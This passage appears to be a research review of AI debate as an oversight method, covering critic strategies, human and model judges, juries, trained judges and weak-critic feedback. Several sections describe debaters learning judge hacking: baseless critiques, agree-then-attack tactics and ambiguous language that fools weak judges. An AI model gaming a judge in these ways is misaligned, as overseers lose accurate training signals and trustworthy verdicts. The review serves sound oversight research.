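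Best-of-N will usually miss rare behaviour. A style of critique that occurs once in a thousand attempts has about a 5% chance of showing up among 50. Reinforcement learning can start from one lucky success and make the style more common until it appears in nearly every debate.

It also chooses separately for each problem, so it gives no extra advantage to tricks that work on all of them. Arcadia Alignment names this as the main thing its method misses. The gap is serious because the severe tone in the MATH runs was one of these tricks.

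The agree-then-attack strategy couldn't have appeared because the critic had only one turn and its prompt forbade it to concede. To keep costs down, Sonnet also wrote its critiques without reasoning privately first, so they often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. By then the judge was less likely to accept it. A trained critic would learn to leave out the false starts, which would make its sound critiques more convincing and its unsound ones harder to spot.

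Arcadia Alignment argues that success with best-of-N is necessary but not sufficient for a debate format to work in training. The claim that it is necessary is less secure, because a format could fail with best-of-N and still work if debaters needed training to acquire the skill it depends on. The group also cites earlier work on reward models in which best-of-N and reinforcement learning produced similar curves of accuracy against reward, though reinforcement learning went further along them. It cautions that the correspondence is less straightforward with two players, and it has not yet compared its results with full training runs.

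With 20 rebuttals to every critique, the method takes about 52,500 calls to the debaters for each problem. That costs about $500, twice as much as one of the MATH training runs. But the method works on a frontier model, and researchers can vary the pressure on each side afterwards without new samples.

### Proposed repairs

The paper on the MATH runs suggests two changes to the rules but reports no test of either. The researchers don't know whether these kinds of changes would make the format sound or whether subtler failures would keep replacing the ones the changes fixed.

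The first repair is a large penalty for the critic when the proposer can show that a critique was unfounded. Suppose the critic earns 1 point for winning and loses 2 if the critique is ruled unfounded. A baseless critique that wins 60% of the time gains nothing on average once 30% of such critiques are exposed. But a sound critique that wins 90% of the time also gains nothing on average if the same procedure wrongly condemns 45% of them. The repair therefore needs someone who can tell sound critiques from unsound ones, and the proposer has an incentive to call them all unsound. The penalty does little if the decision falls to the judge that the critic has already fooled. A program could check some claims, such as whether a quotation appears in the solution, but it couldn't check a complaint that a proof is not rigorous enough.

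The second suggestion is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. The critic could no longer tailor its last turn to the rebuttal. But it could still agree at first and attack at the end, because the proposer would write its final statement without seeing the attack. Banning new objections in the last turn would address this more directly. Liu and colleagues had a similar rule against new evidence in rebuttals. The judge also has to read simultaneous statements in some order. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had its debaters speak simultaneously and still ran the model-judged debates in both orders, but it didn't train the debaters.

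Giving the proposer the last word has had more testing, with mixed results. It helped DeepMind's weakened judge but lowered accuracy on Arcadia Alignment's Lean proofs, where the advantage of speaking last seems to have passed to the proposer.

Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, which should give a critic a better option than attacking a correct solution. These runs did no better than training without a critic, and possibly worse. Changing the prompts looks even less promising. Their critic became adversarial whatever its prompt asked for, and when they told the proposer to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to nearly the usual peak. They now regard judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players, such as the word limits they used.

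The MATH researchers also tried having two proposers each offer a solution and argue about whose is better, so that neither gains just by getting an answer rejected. The two models often wrote essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued over irrelevant details.

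## Do human judges give better feedback than weaker models?

The judges in all of these training runs were language models, and the weaker ones were easy to fool. People might be harder to fool, or at least make different mistakes. Several studies have tested people as judges, but none trained debaters on the verdicts, so we can only use the accuracy of those verdicts to infer how well they would work as a reward.

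### The same debates, judged by people and by models

The most direct comparison is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were eight models and 507 people without expertise in the subjects, spread over five experiments.

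Each person first chose between two general claims, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that roughly half held the false belief. Each person then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. One true statement was that a US ban in the 1970s held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights. The false alternative was that the government had funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. One debater pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976, while the other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't work yet.

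Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate, and answered the question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a consultant instead of reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The models judged the debates under two conditions. In one, they answered from their own knowledge. In the other, their instructions assigned them a general belief, which was true half the time. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

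| Judge | Own beliefs, before and after debate | Assigned beliefs, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6%* | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The other three judges were small open models. All three became less accurate when they judged from their own knowledge, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

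### Different starting points

The human judges had much more room to improve than the larger models, which started at around 85% accuracy or higher, probably because the facts were in their training data. A judge that starts at 85% has almost six right answers to lose for every wrong one it can correct, so it is fairer to compare how often judges abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. Both can be calculated from the published percentages.

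| Judge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| People, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate, own beliefs | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate, assigned beliefs | 31 of 207 (15%) | 25 of 189 (13%) |

Consultancy changed many people's minds, but about as often away from the truth as towards it. Debate changed fewer minds, mostly towards the truth.

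When Claude Sonnet 4 used its own knowledge, it abandoned right answers about as often as people did. People corrected wrong answers twice as often as Sonnet did, but Sonnet had only 28 wrong answers to correct, so this difference could be due to chance. If people had started at 85% accuracy and switched answers at the same rates, debate would have lowered their accuracy to about 81%. If Sonnet had started at 41%, debate would have raised its accuracy to about 47%. The switching rates might change with starting accuracy, but the difference in starting accuracy alone could explain why people improved and Sonnet got worse.

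Assigning beliefs made the comparison fairer, because the models then started near 50% accuracy. Debate still didn't help Sonnet. With a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%, but with a false one it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Before the debates, Sonnet gave 26 right answers despite a false belief, and it abandoned 23 of them afterwards. Among people who started with a false belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but this change was not significant on its own and left them below chance.

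Sonnet may simply have been following instructions. Its prompt told it to answer from the assigned perspective, but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have seemed contradictory. The debaters also had to argue in line with the general beliefs, so a debate made it clearer which statement fitted the assigned perspective. A model that played its part well could therefore move towards the false statement without being persuaded.

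Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o both improved significantly under the same instructions, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. On this account, Sonnet may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small open models were too far below them. The idea that a judge can be too close fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic has to be better than the judge. But people still improved, even though they were presumably the furthest below the debaters on these subjects, and in Kenton and colleagues' training runs a deliberately weakened judge gained the most from an extra round.

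### Improvement and usefulness as a reward

A reward depends on the judge's accuracy after the debate, not on how much the debate improved it. When a judge has to pick one of two statements, its reward gap is twice its accuracy minus one. Debate moved the human judges' gap from −0.17 to 0.15. Rewards based on their first answers would have trained debaters towards the false statements, while rewards based on their later answers would have slightly favoured the true ones. Even that slight advantage is uncertain, because with only 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%.

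Sonnet's gap was 0.58 after the debates, even though the debates made Sonnet less accurate. On these questions, a developer would get a much stronger training signal from Sonnet than from the human judges, and an even stronger one from Sonnet without a debate. But this advantage comes from facts that Sonnet already knew, so it is weak evidence about questions that the judge can't answer from memory, which are the ones debate is meant for.

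### When the judge knows which answer the model prefers

Carro and colleagues assigned the statements, so the judges couldn't tell which one the debating model believed. A real overseer often knows which answer the model prefers and that the model is usually right. This encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could discuss each question with a language model that they knew was right most of the time but not always. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly beforehand. People were right about 55% of the time before the conversations and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by accepting every answer the model had given.

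If the participants had accepted every answer, however, they would have been useless as a source of reward, because their reward gap would have been zero. They sided against the model's wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases, and their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of its right answers. The resulting gap of about 0.2 would have given the model something to learn from, even though the participants were less accurate than it was. The model was partly responsible for this, since in 20 of the 72 cases it argued for the right answer during the conversation after getting the question wrong beforehand.

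Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, which is the improvement that matters most for training.

More time and outside sources didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They all saw GPT-4's answer, and half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Experts thought that when the answer was wrong, at least one item on the list would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth. But the group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, no better than GPT-4's own 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers,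 including the wrong ones.

### Confident judges and misleading debates

In the detective debates by Liu and colleagues, the judges didn't know the story beforehand and had no reason to think that either debater was usually right. They still did poorly, with about 52% of the 369 participants picking the real culprit. The task was deliberately hard, because the innocent suspect in each debate was the one that readers of the original story had suspected most. Nobody answered without a debate, so we can't tell from the study whether debate helped.

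Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first. But they used only four stories and kept the same speaking order each time a story was used, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another.

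Liu and colleagues' participants who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Confidence predicted accuracy better in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where judges who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. The rewritten speeches in Liu and colleagues' study may explain some of this difference, since their more confident participants were slightly more likely to choose the side whose speeches used the rhetorical techniques.

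Spotting those techniques didn't make people more accurate. The 30% who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). But half of the rewrites supported the truth, so distrusting the rewritten side was as likely to hurt as to help.

Concrete evidence seemed more useful, at least in one story. The thief, who wore high heels, had left dents in a bedroom carpet, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, had a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 participants who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. In another story, participants who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence but haven't tested whether this helps.

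### What a jury can repair

If one judge is unreliable, a developer could ask several and take the majority's verdict. *Condorcet's jury theorem* describes when this works. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) explains that if judges vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows, but if each is right less than half the time, it approaches zero. The table applies this to the people in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, first to all of them and then to those who began with a false belief.

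| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 61% | 66% | 94% |
| 44.4% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

The top row is too optimistic because it assumes that every question is equally hard. When most people make the same mistake on a question, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' easiest story, 72% of the people who explained their verdicts were right, so a jury of seven would be right about 90% of the time. In the hardest, about a missing briefcase, only 29% of them were right, so a jury of seven would be right about 11% of the time. Averaging the votes doesn't remove shared errors either, whether the votes come from different people or from asking one model repeatedly.

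Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make the theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. In a recursive debate, which breaks a claim into smaller ones, a dishonest debater may be able to steer it towards a claim that the judge gets wrong. A larger jury doesn't protect against a blind spot that its members share, but if their blind spots differ, the debater has to find a claim that fools most of them at once.

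For this reason, Voudouris and colleagues consider a jury's average accuracy less important than its accuracy on the worst claim a debater can reach. None of the experiments measured this worst-case accuracy, because the debaters argued for fixed statements. UK AISI cites earlier OpenAI studies in which malicious human debaters could win with ambiguous language. A jury would help against this only if some jurors noticed the ambiguity.

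### Juries of people and juries of models

To test voting by human judges, Carro and colleagues took existing participants who had read the same debate and afterwards formed 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant, and larger than in any other format.

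Most of the gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Individual judges in an overlapping sample were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, and majorities of three judges were right 62.5% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, the majority should be right about 67% of the time. The shortfall could mean that judges made the same mistakes, but 72 groups are too few to distinguish 62.5% from 67%.

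Letting people discuss the debate for three to ten minutes didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The model juries had a harder task. Most consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues gave a bare majority of each jury one general belief and the rest the opposite belief, and the majority's belief was true in half the juries. The accuracy of three-judge votes rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, which was not significant, and seven judges did no better than three. This is unsurprising, because a majority with a false belief will normally vote for it unless the debate changes enough minds. The experiment shows that voting doesn't remove an error that most jurors share, but it isn't a fair test of juries whose members make different errors.

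When these juries had to agree, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because more than half of the judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with about 5% of those in the majority. Fewer judges switched when they didn't have to agree, but minority judges who were right still switched more often than those who were wrong (26% against 18% in juries of three).

Carro and colleagues formed mixed juries by drawing jurors at random from five models and giving each a random demographic profile. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed juries from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of juries of seven Sonnets. We can't tell whether the mix of models or the profiles were responsible. They didn't test mixed juries that vote independently, which is the setup closest to what Condorcet's theorem assumes. Independent voting would also suit training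 better than forced agreement, because the share of votes gives a graded reward.

### The cost of human verdicts

Even accurate human judges would be too expensive to use directly in most training runs. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The 2026 debate runs on MATH problems needed 512 verdicts per step, or about 51,000 in 100 steps. At the $4.50 Liu and colleagues paid each participant for one verdict, human judges would cost about $230,000 for those 100 steps, compared with about $250 for a whole run with a model as judge. Juries of three would triple the human cost.

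A developer would therefore probably collect fewer human verdicts and train a model to imitate them. The model would tend to average out mistakes that differ from person to person and learn those that most people share. It would behave much like a very large jury, and on questions like the one about the missing briefcase, it would reward the wrong answer almost every time.

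## Does it help to train the judge or to ask it for more than a verdict?

Developers can train a judge to imitate human verdicts. They could instead train it on answers they know to be right, while exposing it to the kind of persuasion it will face. They could also keep the judge they have and ask it for more than a verdict, such as a probability or a written comment.

### Training a judge on evidence chosen to persuade it

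The theory of debate assumes that the judge's only weakness is limited computing power. In August 2026, researchers rebuilt the 2018 digit experiment to see what happens when training brings a judge closer to that assumption. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge, a small image classifier, see only four. The judge had learned from randomly chosen cells. It recognised 60.6% of handwritten digits from four random cells and could reach 99.2% from the best four cells for each image.

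In consultancy, the proposer says what the image shows and picks all four cells. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's claim. A program, rather than a trained model, plays both roles by searching the possible moves and choosing the best one against the current judge. The results therefore show where optimisation leads, but not how a model would get there.

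The researchers varied the optimisation pressure with *quantilizers*. An ordinary optimiser takes the highest-scoring option, whereas a quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, which here meant choosing cells at random. With q = 1 it ignores the scores, and as q shrinks it approaches the optimiser. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If one random choice in 1,000 would fool the judge, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes such a choice at most once in 100.

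The table shows how often the proposer's claim was right with a frozen judge. The researchers removed the simple statistical differences between classes from the "flattened" images.

| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, full pressure | Debate, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, flattened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing, flattened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
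| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

The random column is high because a proposer that can't choose the cells does best by claiming whatever the judge favours on average over all 58,905 sets of four. That average is right far more often than a single guess by the judge. As the pressure rose, consultancy got worse on all six sets of images, while debate stayed close to where it started. Even at its best setting, debate beat simple averaging by less than three points. The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the proposer away from the rare cells that fool the judge.

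They then trained judges during play, updating the judge after each game towards the true class, given the cells and the proposer's claim. Consultancy now reached 94.4% on digits, and debates with one move per side reached between 93.4% and 94.1%. On the flattened clothing images, consultancy reached 75.5%, up from 50.6% with the frozen judge, and debate was again about the same. The frozen judge faced a more thorough search, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But in a follow-up with trained judges, searching more sets of cells improved the result, from 73.6% with 324 sets to 76.6% with 1,296, whereas more pressure had made the proposer worse against a frozen judge.

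The trained judges mostly accepted the proposer's claims. But unlike a judge that accepts everything, they assigned less confidence to a claim when the visible cells contradicted it, which was enough to keep the proposer from benefiting from many false claims.

Two of the designs failed. In one, both players named a class and the judge saw only the cells. The opponent often named the same class as the proposer, which fixed the score at zero, so neither player had an incentive to show the judge any particular cells. The judge's accuracy was about 58%, no better than with random cells, although the proposer's was about 90%. Making the opponent wait until after the last cell to name its class raised the judge's accuracy to between 81% and 88%.

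In the other failed design, the judge learned to predict only whether the claim was correct. In ten of 13 runs, the proposer's accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance with ten classes, while the judge's training error kept falling. A likely explanation is that once nine claims in ten are false, a judge can do well by giving every claim a 10% chance of being correct, and every claim then earns the same reward. The researchers recommend training judges to give a probability for each possible answer, but they don't know how to do this for open-ended questions.

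The judges were tiny and the images were simple, so even random evidence was informative. A few random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it, so averaging would be a much weaker alternative to debate for such questions.

### Trained judges for language models

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training a judge and debaters together, all versions of Claude 2. The debaters argued about a passage that the judge couldn't see. They learned to persuade the judge, while the judge learned to predict the right answer from their arguments. On new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% in 50 training steps. A second judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed near 67%, so the improvement came from reading arguments better, not from memorising answers. However, stronger debaters didn't clearly make the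 judge more accurate.

Debaters did have that effect a year later. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the judge first and then froze it. They wanted to use its confidence as the reward, which works best if the judge is *calibrated*, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. GPT-4-Turbo was badly overconfident. It also agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

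Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on about 1,600 debate and consultancy transcripts, labelled with human judges' verdicts and confidence. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong. They measured the fine-tuned judge's confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name, which was better calibrated than a percentage it wrote out.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and they also argued about a hidden story. At each turn, the researchers sampled two versions of a speech, played out the rest of the debate from each, and compared the judge's final confidence. Training made the more successful speech more likely, with a larger adjustment when the difference in confidence was larger. In a side test, debaters trained this way on the logarithm of the judge's confidence won 67% of debates against debaters trained only on which speech had done better. Using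 the confidence itself worked even better. The size of the judge's preference helped the debaters learn to win, but this test didn't measure whether it helped the judge find the truth.

By the end of training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate at judging debates, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for its accuracy. Consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge got no better at judging them. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had at first. The debaters' win rates under the original judge and an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked on one judge.

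The opponent's replies contributed little. One-turn debates, where neither side could answer the other, gave the same accuracy as two-turn debates. Two independent consultants presented side by side gave 75% accuracy, against 77% for debate. Much of debate's benefit therefore came from showing the judge the evidence for both answers.

Fine-tuning a judge doesn't always make debate work. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller, 2024) reports gains of about 6 points for weaker judges. The results were mixed when the judge was the same model as the debaters and was fine-tuned on 500 examples.

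### Using debates to train a weak supervisor

A trained judge can also label data for a stronger model. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model argue over whether an answer was correct. They added the debate transcript to each question and fine-tuned four 7-billion-parameter models on the true labels, each with transcripts from a different run of the debates. They then averaged the four models' predictions to label new questions and trained the larger model on those labels.

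On a set of science questions, the small model was 90.0% accurate without debates, and the large model reached 93.4% when trained on true labels. Training the large model on the small model's ordinary labels gave 91.5%, which recovers 44% of the gap. Training it on labels from the debate-trained models gave 92.6%, which recovers 76%. The gains on two reading tasks were smaller, at 0.6 and 0.7 points.

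The fourth result means little, though it looks as good as the others. On a set of human preferences, the share of the gap recovered rose from 35% to 70%, but every model scored between 48.8% and 50.8% on a two-way choice, which is close to chance.

Lang and colleagues never trained the debaters to persuade the small models. Their results show that debates can contain useful information for a supervisor that is being trained, but not whether the supervisor would still benefit after the debaters had learned to exploit it.

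### Where the labels come from, and what happens when the judge changes

Most of these judges learned from true answers. A developer who has true answers for a task can use them to reward the proposer directly, as in RLVR, and doesn't need a judge. Without true answers, the labels have to come from other tasks or from people, whose shared errors the judge will learn.

Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge and debaters together on questions with known answers, then freezing the judge and training new debaters on a different task. The new task's answer key would be used only to measure the result. This depends on judging skill carrying over between tasks. The frozen image judge gives reason to doubt that it will, because that judge was well suited to random cells but easily fooled when debaters chose the cells. On a new task, both the questions and the debaters' tricks would be unfamiliar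 to the judge.

Continuing to train the judge would help it keep up with the debaters, but every update changes how much weight it gives an argument. If debaters learn to win with long quotations and the judge then learns to discount them, the debaters are left with a strategy suited to the old judge. In Lechner and colleagues' model, debaters use old verdicts to rule out arguments, which is safe only if the judge keeps following the same rule. Reward curves also become harder to interpret, since a fall could mean that the debaters got worse or that the judge got stricter.

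The image experiments couldn't show this problem. Their program computed the best reply to the new judge after every update, so the players never had to unlearn strategies learned against the previous judge. The lack of instability in those experiments is therefore little evidence about what happens when two language models train against each other.

A judge trained on correct answers might also learn to solve the questions itself and ignore the debaters, which would leave a critic with nothing to learn from. Radhakrishnan's judge couldn't do this because the passage was hidden from it, but a judge of math problems could.

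Kenton and colleagues avoided these complications by keeping their judge frozen and relying on the debate itself to improve its verdicts.

### One bit, a probability or a written comment

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less about whether the answer is right. When half the answers are correct, a vote from a judge that accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones carries about 0.12 bits about correctness. If the judge accepts 55% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, the vote carries about 0.002 bits. A written comment can convey more than a single vote can. For example, identifying the one wrong step in a 16-step solution takes four bits.

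| Judge's response | What it can convey | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the judge accepts the answer | A lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution |
| Probability | How far an argument moved the judge | Overconfidence hides small differences, and a judge calibrated on average can still be wrong about one kind of question |
| Written comment | Which step or condition needs attention | A false objection can make a model abandon a right answer |

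In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) place written feedback between scores, which carry very little information, and full demonstrations, which carry a lot but are expensive. The model won't have feedback when people use it, so they propose training it to match the answers it gives after reading the feedback, or to predict the feedback itself.

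Debate experiments already produce written feedback but don't use it. DeepMind's judge often wrote thousands of words before its verdict, but only its votes counted toward the reward. Showing a critic that text could help it learn why the judge had missed a sound objection. It would also show the critic which claims the judge doesn't check.

### Learning from a weak critic

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have the weak model comment on the strong model's answer, which is less demanding than giving a verdict. The comment only has to point in a useful direction, for example to a condition that the answer ignores. The strong model then decides what to change.

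They first tried this without training, using a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model and a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of several attempts was right. In the last three rows, all attempts at a question received the same critique. The "helpful" critique had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "harmful" critique had done the opposite.

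| Critique | GPQA, 4 attempts | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 74.8% | 83.8% | 72.3% |
| Written for each answer | 77.3% | 90.4% | 84.6% |
| Helpful | 80.3% | 92.4% | 86.0% |
| Random | 72.2% | 87.4% | 83.0% |
| Harmful | 68.2% | 83.3% | 81.6% |

With four attempts on GPQA, the model scored 6.6 points lower with harmful critiques than with no critique, and random critiques also lowered its score somewhat. On IFEval, however, it scored 9 points higher with harmful critiques than with none. Most of the gain on IFEval probably came from having a second try at the instructions, but Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, which would have shown whether it did.

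They then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. Their method, *on-policy critique distillation*, repeats these steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model writes a critique of each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer after reading its critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
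5. For each critique that passes, the strong model goes through its original answer again with the critique in view and gives a probability for every possible next word. Training moves the model's probabilities *without* the critique towards these.

The fifth step gives feedback on every word, whereas an ordinary reward gives one number for the whole answer. Because the strong model writes new answers in each round, the critiques address its current mistakes.

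Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The GPQA experiment used smaller Qwen models, with 129 questions for training and 121 for testing. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. Jin and colleagues suggest that weak critiques provide a noisier signal for scientific reasoning, where every step has to be right.

The filter limits what we can conclude about oversight from these results. It checks each revised answer for correctness, so the method as tested needs an answer key. A developer with that key could use RLVR instead, and Jin and colleagues don't report how well RLVR would have done on the same questions. Without the key, a judge would have to decide which revisions were correct, and its errors would let harmful critiques through the filter. The critic also had nothing to gain by misleading the strong model, whereas a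 critic trained to get its suggestions past a weak judge would have an incentive to mislead.

### Accepting only what survives a check

Another way to handle an unreliable judge is to rely on a series of checks instead of its overall opinion. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes that a person accept a model's claim only after it has passed enough checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. The proposal is meant for reviewing finished answers, but the same rule could supply a reward for training.

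In their example, a model says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel don't overlap, and checks one at random against the original records. If there are J requirements and at least one fails, a correctly performed check misses the problem with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. The person performs the check correctly with probability at least c, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

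1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this number. The person rejects the claim after a single failed check and accepts it when the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model chooses its answers. Persuasive explanations add no evidence unless they lead to a check.

The number of checks can be very large. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, a claim needs 332 passes. A true claim must pass every check, so a single mistake by the person could reject it. To guarantee that 90% of true claims get through, the person could make no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks. For a list this short, checking every requirement once would be much quicker.

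Better checks can lower the maximum rate at which people accept false claims. To test whether C is the product of two matrices A and B, a person can pick a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about human error, five of these checks accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. Multiplying the matrices in full accepts up to 6.2% of false claims, which is above their 5% target, and at least 93.8% of true ones. Both methods guarantee a reward gap of about 0.88 between true and false claims, so they are almost equally good as a source of reward.

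That guarantee makes the method attractive for training. In the experiments on faulty checkers, a model could close the reward gap by finding wrong answers that the checker accepted. Here, if the assumptions are true, the limit on false acceptance holds against every strategy, so the proposer can't learn to exceed it.

The hardest assumption is that the person's value of c holds for every check, even if the model presents accurate records in a deliberately confusing way. An average success rate from a trial with volunteers wouldn't establish this. The task also needs a definite right answer and a way to divide it into checks, which a research plan may not have. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the method on people.

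They ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but left out the prescribed checks and the acceptance rule. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the first answer unchanged. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult expert questions.

| Proposer and questioner | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 67% | 15% | 0.52 |
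| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 54% | 4% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | −0.07 |

Haiku was a useful judge of Sonnet's answers on GPQA. When Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers, Haiku accepted only 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was told that it faced a smaller model. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Haiku could ask questions, but it lacked the knowledge to check the replies.
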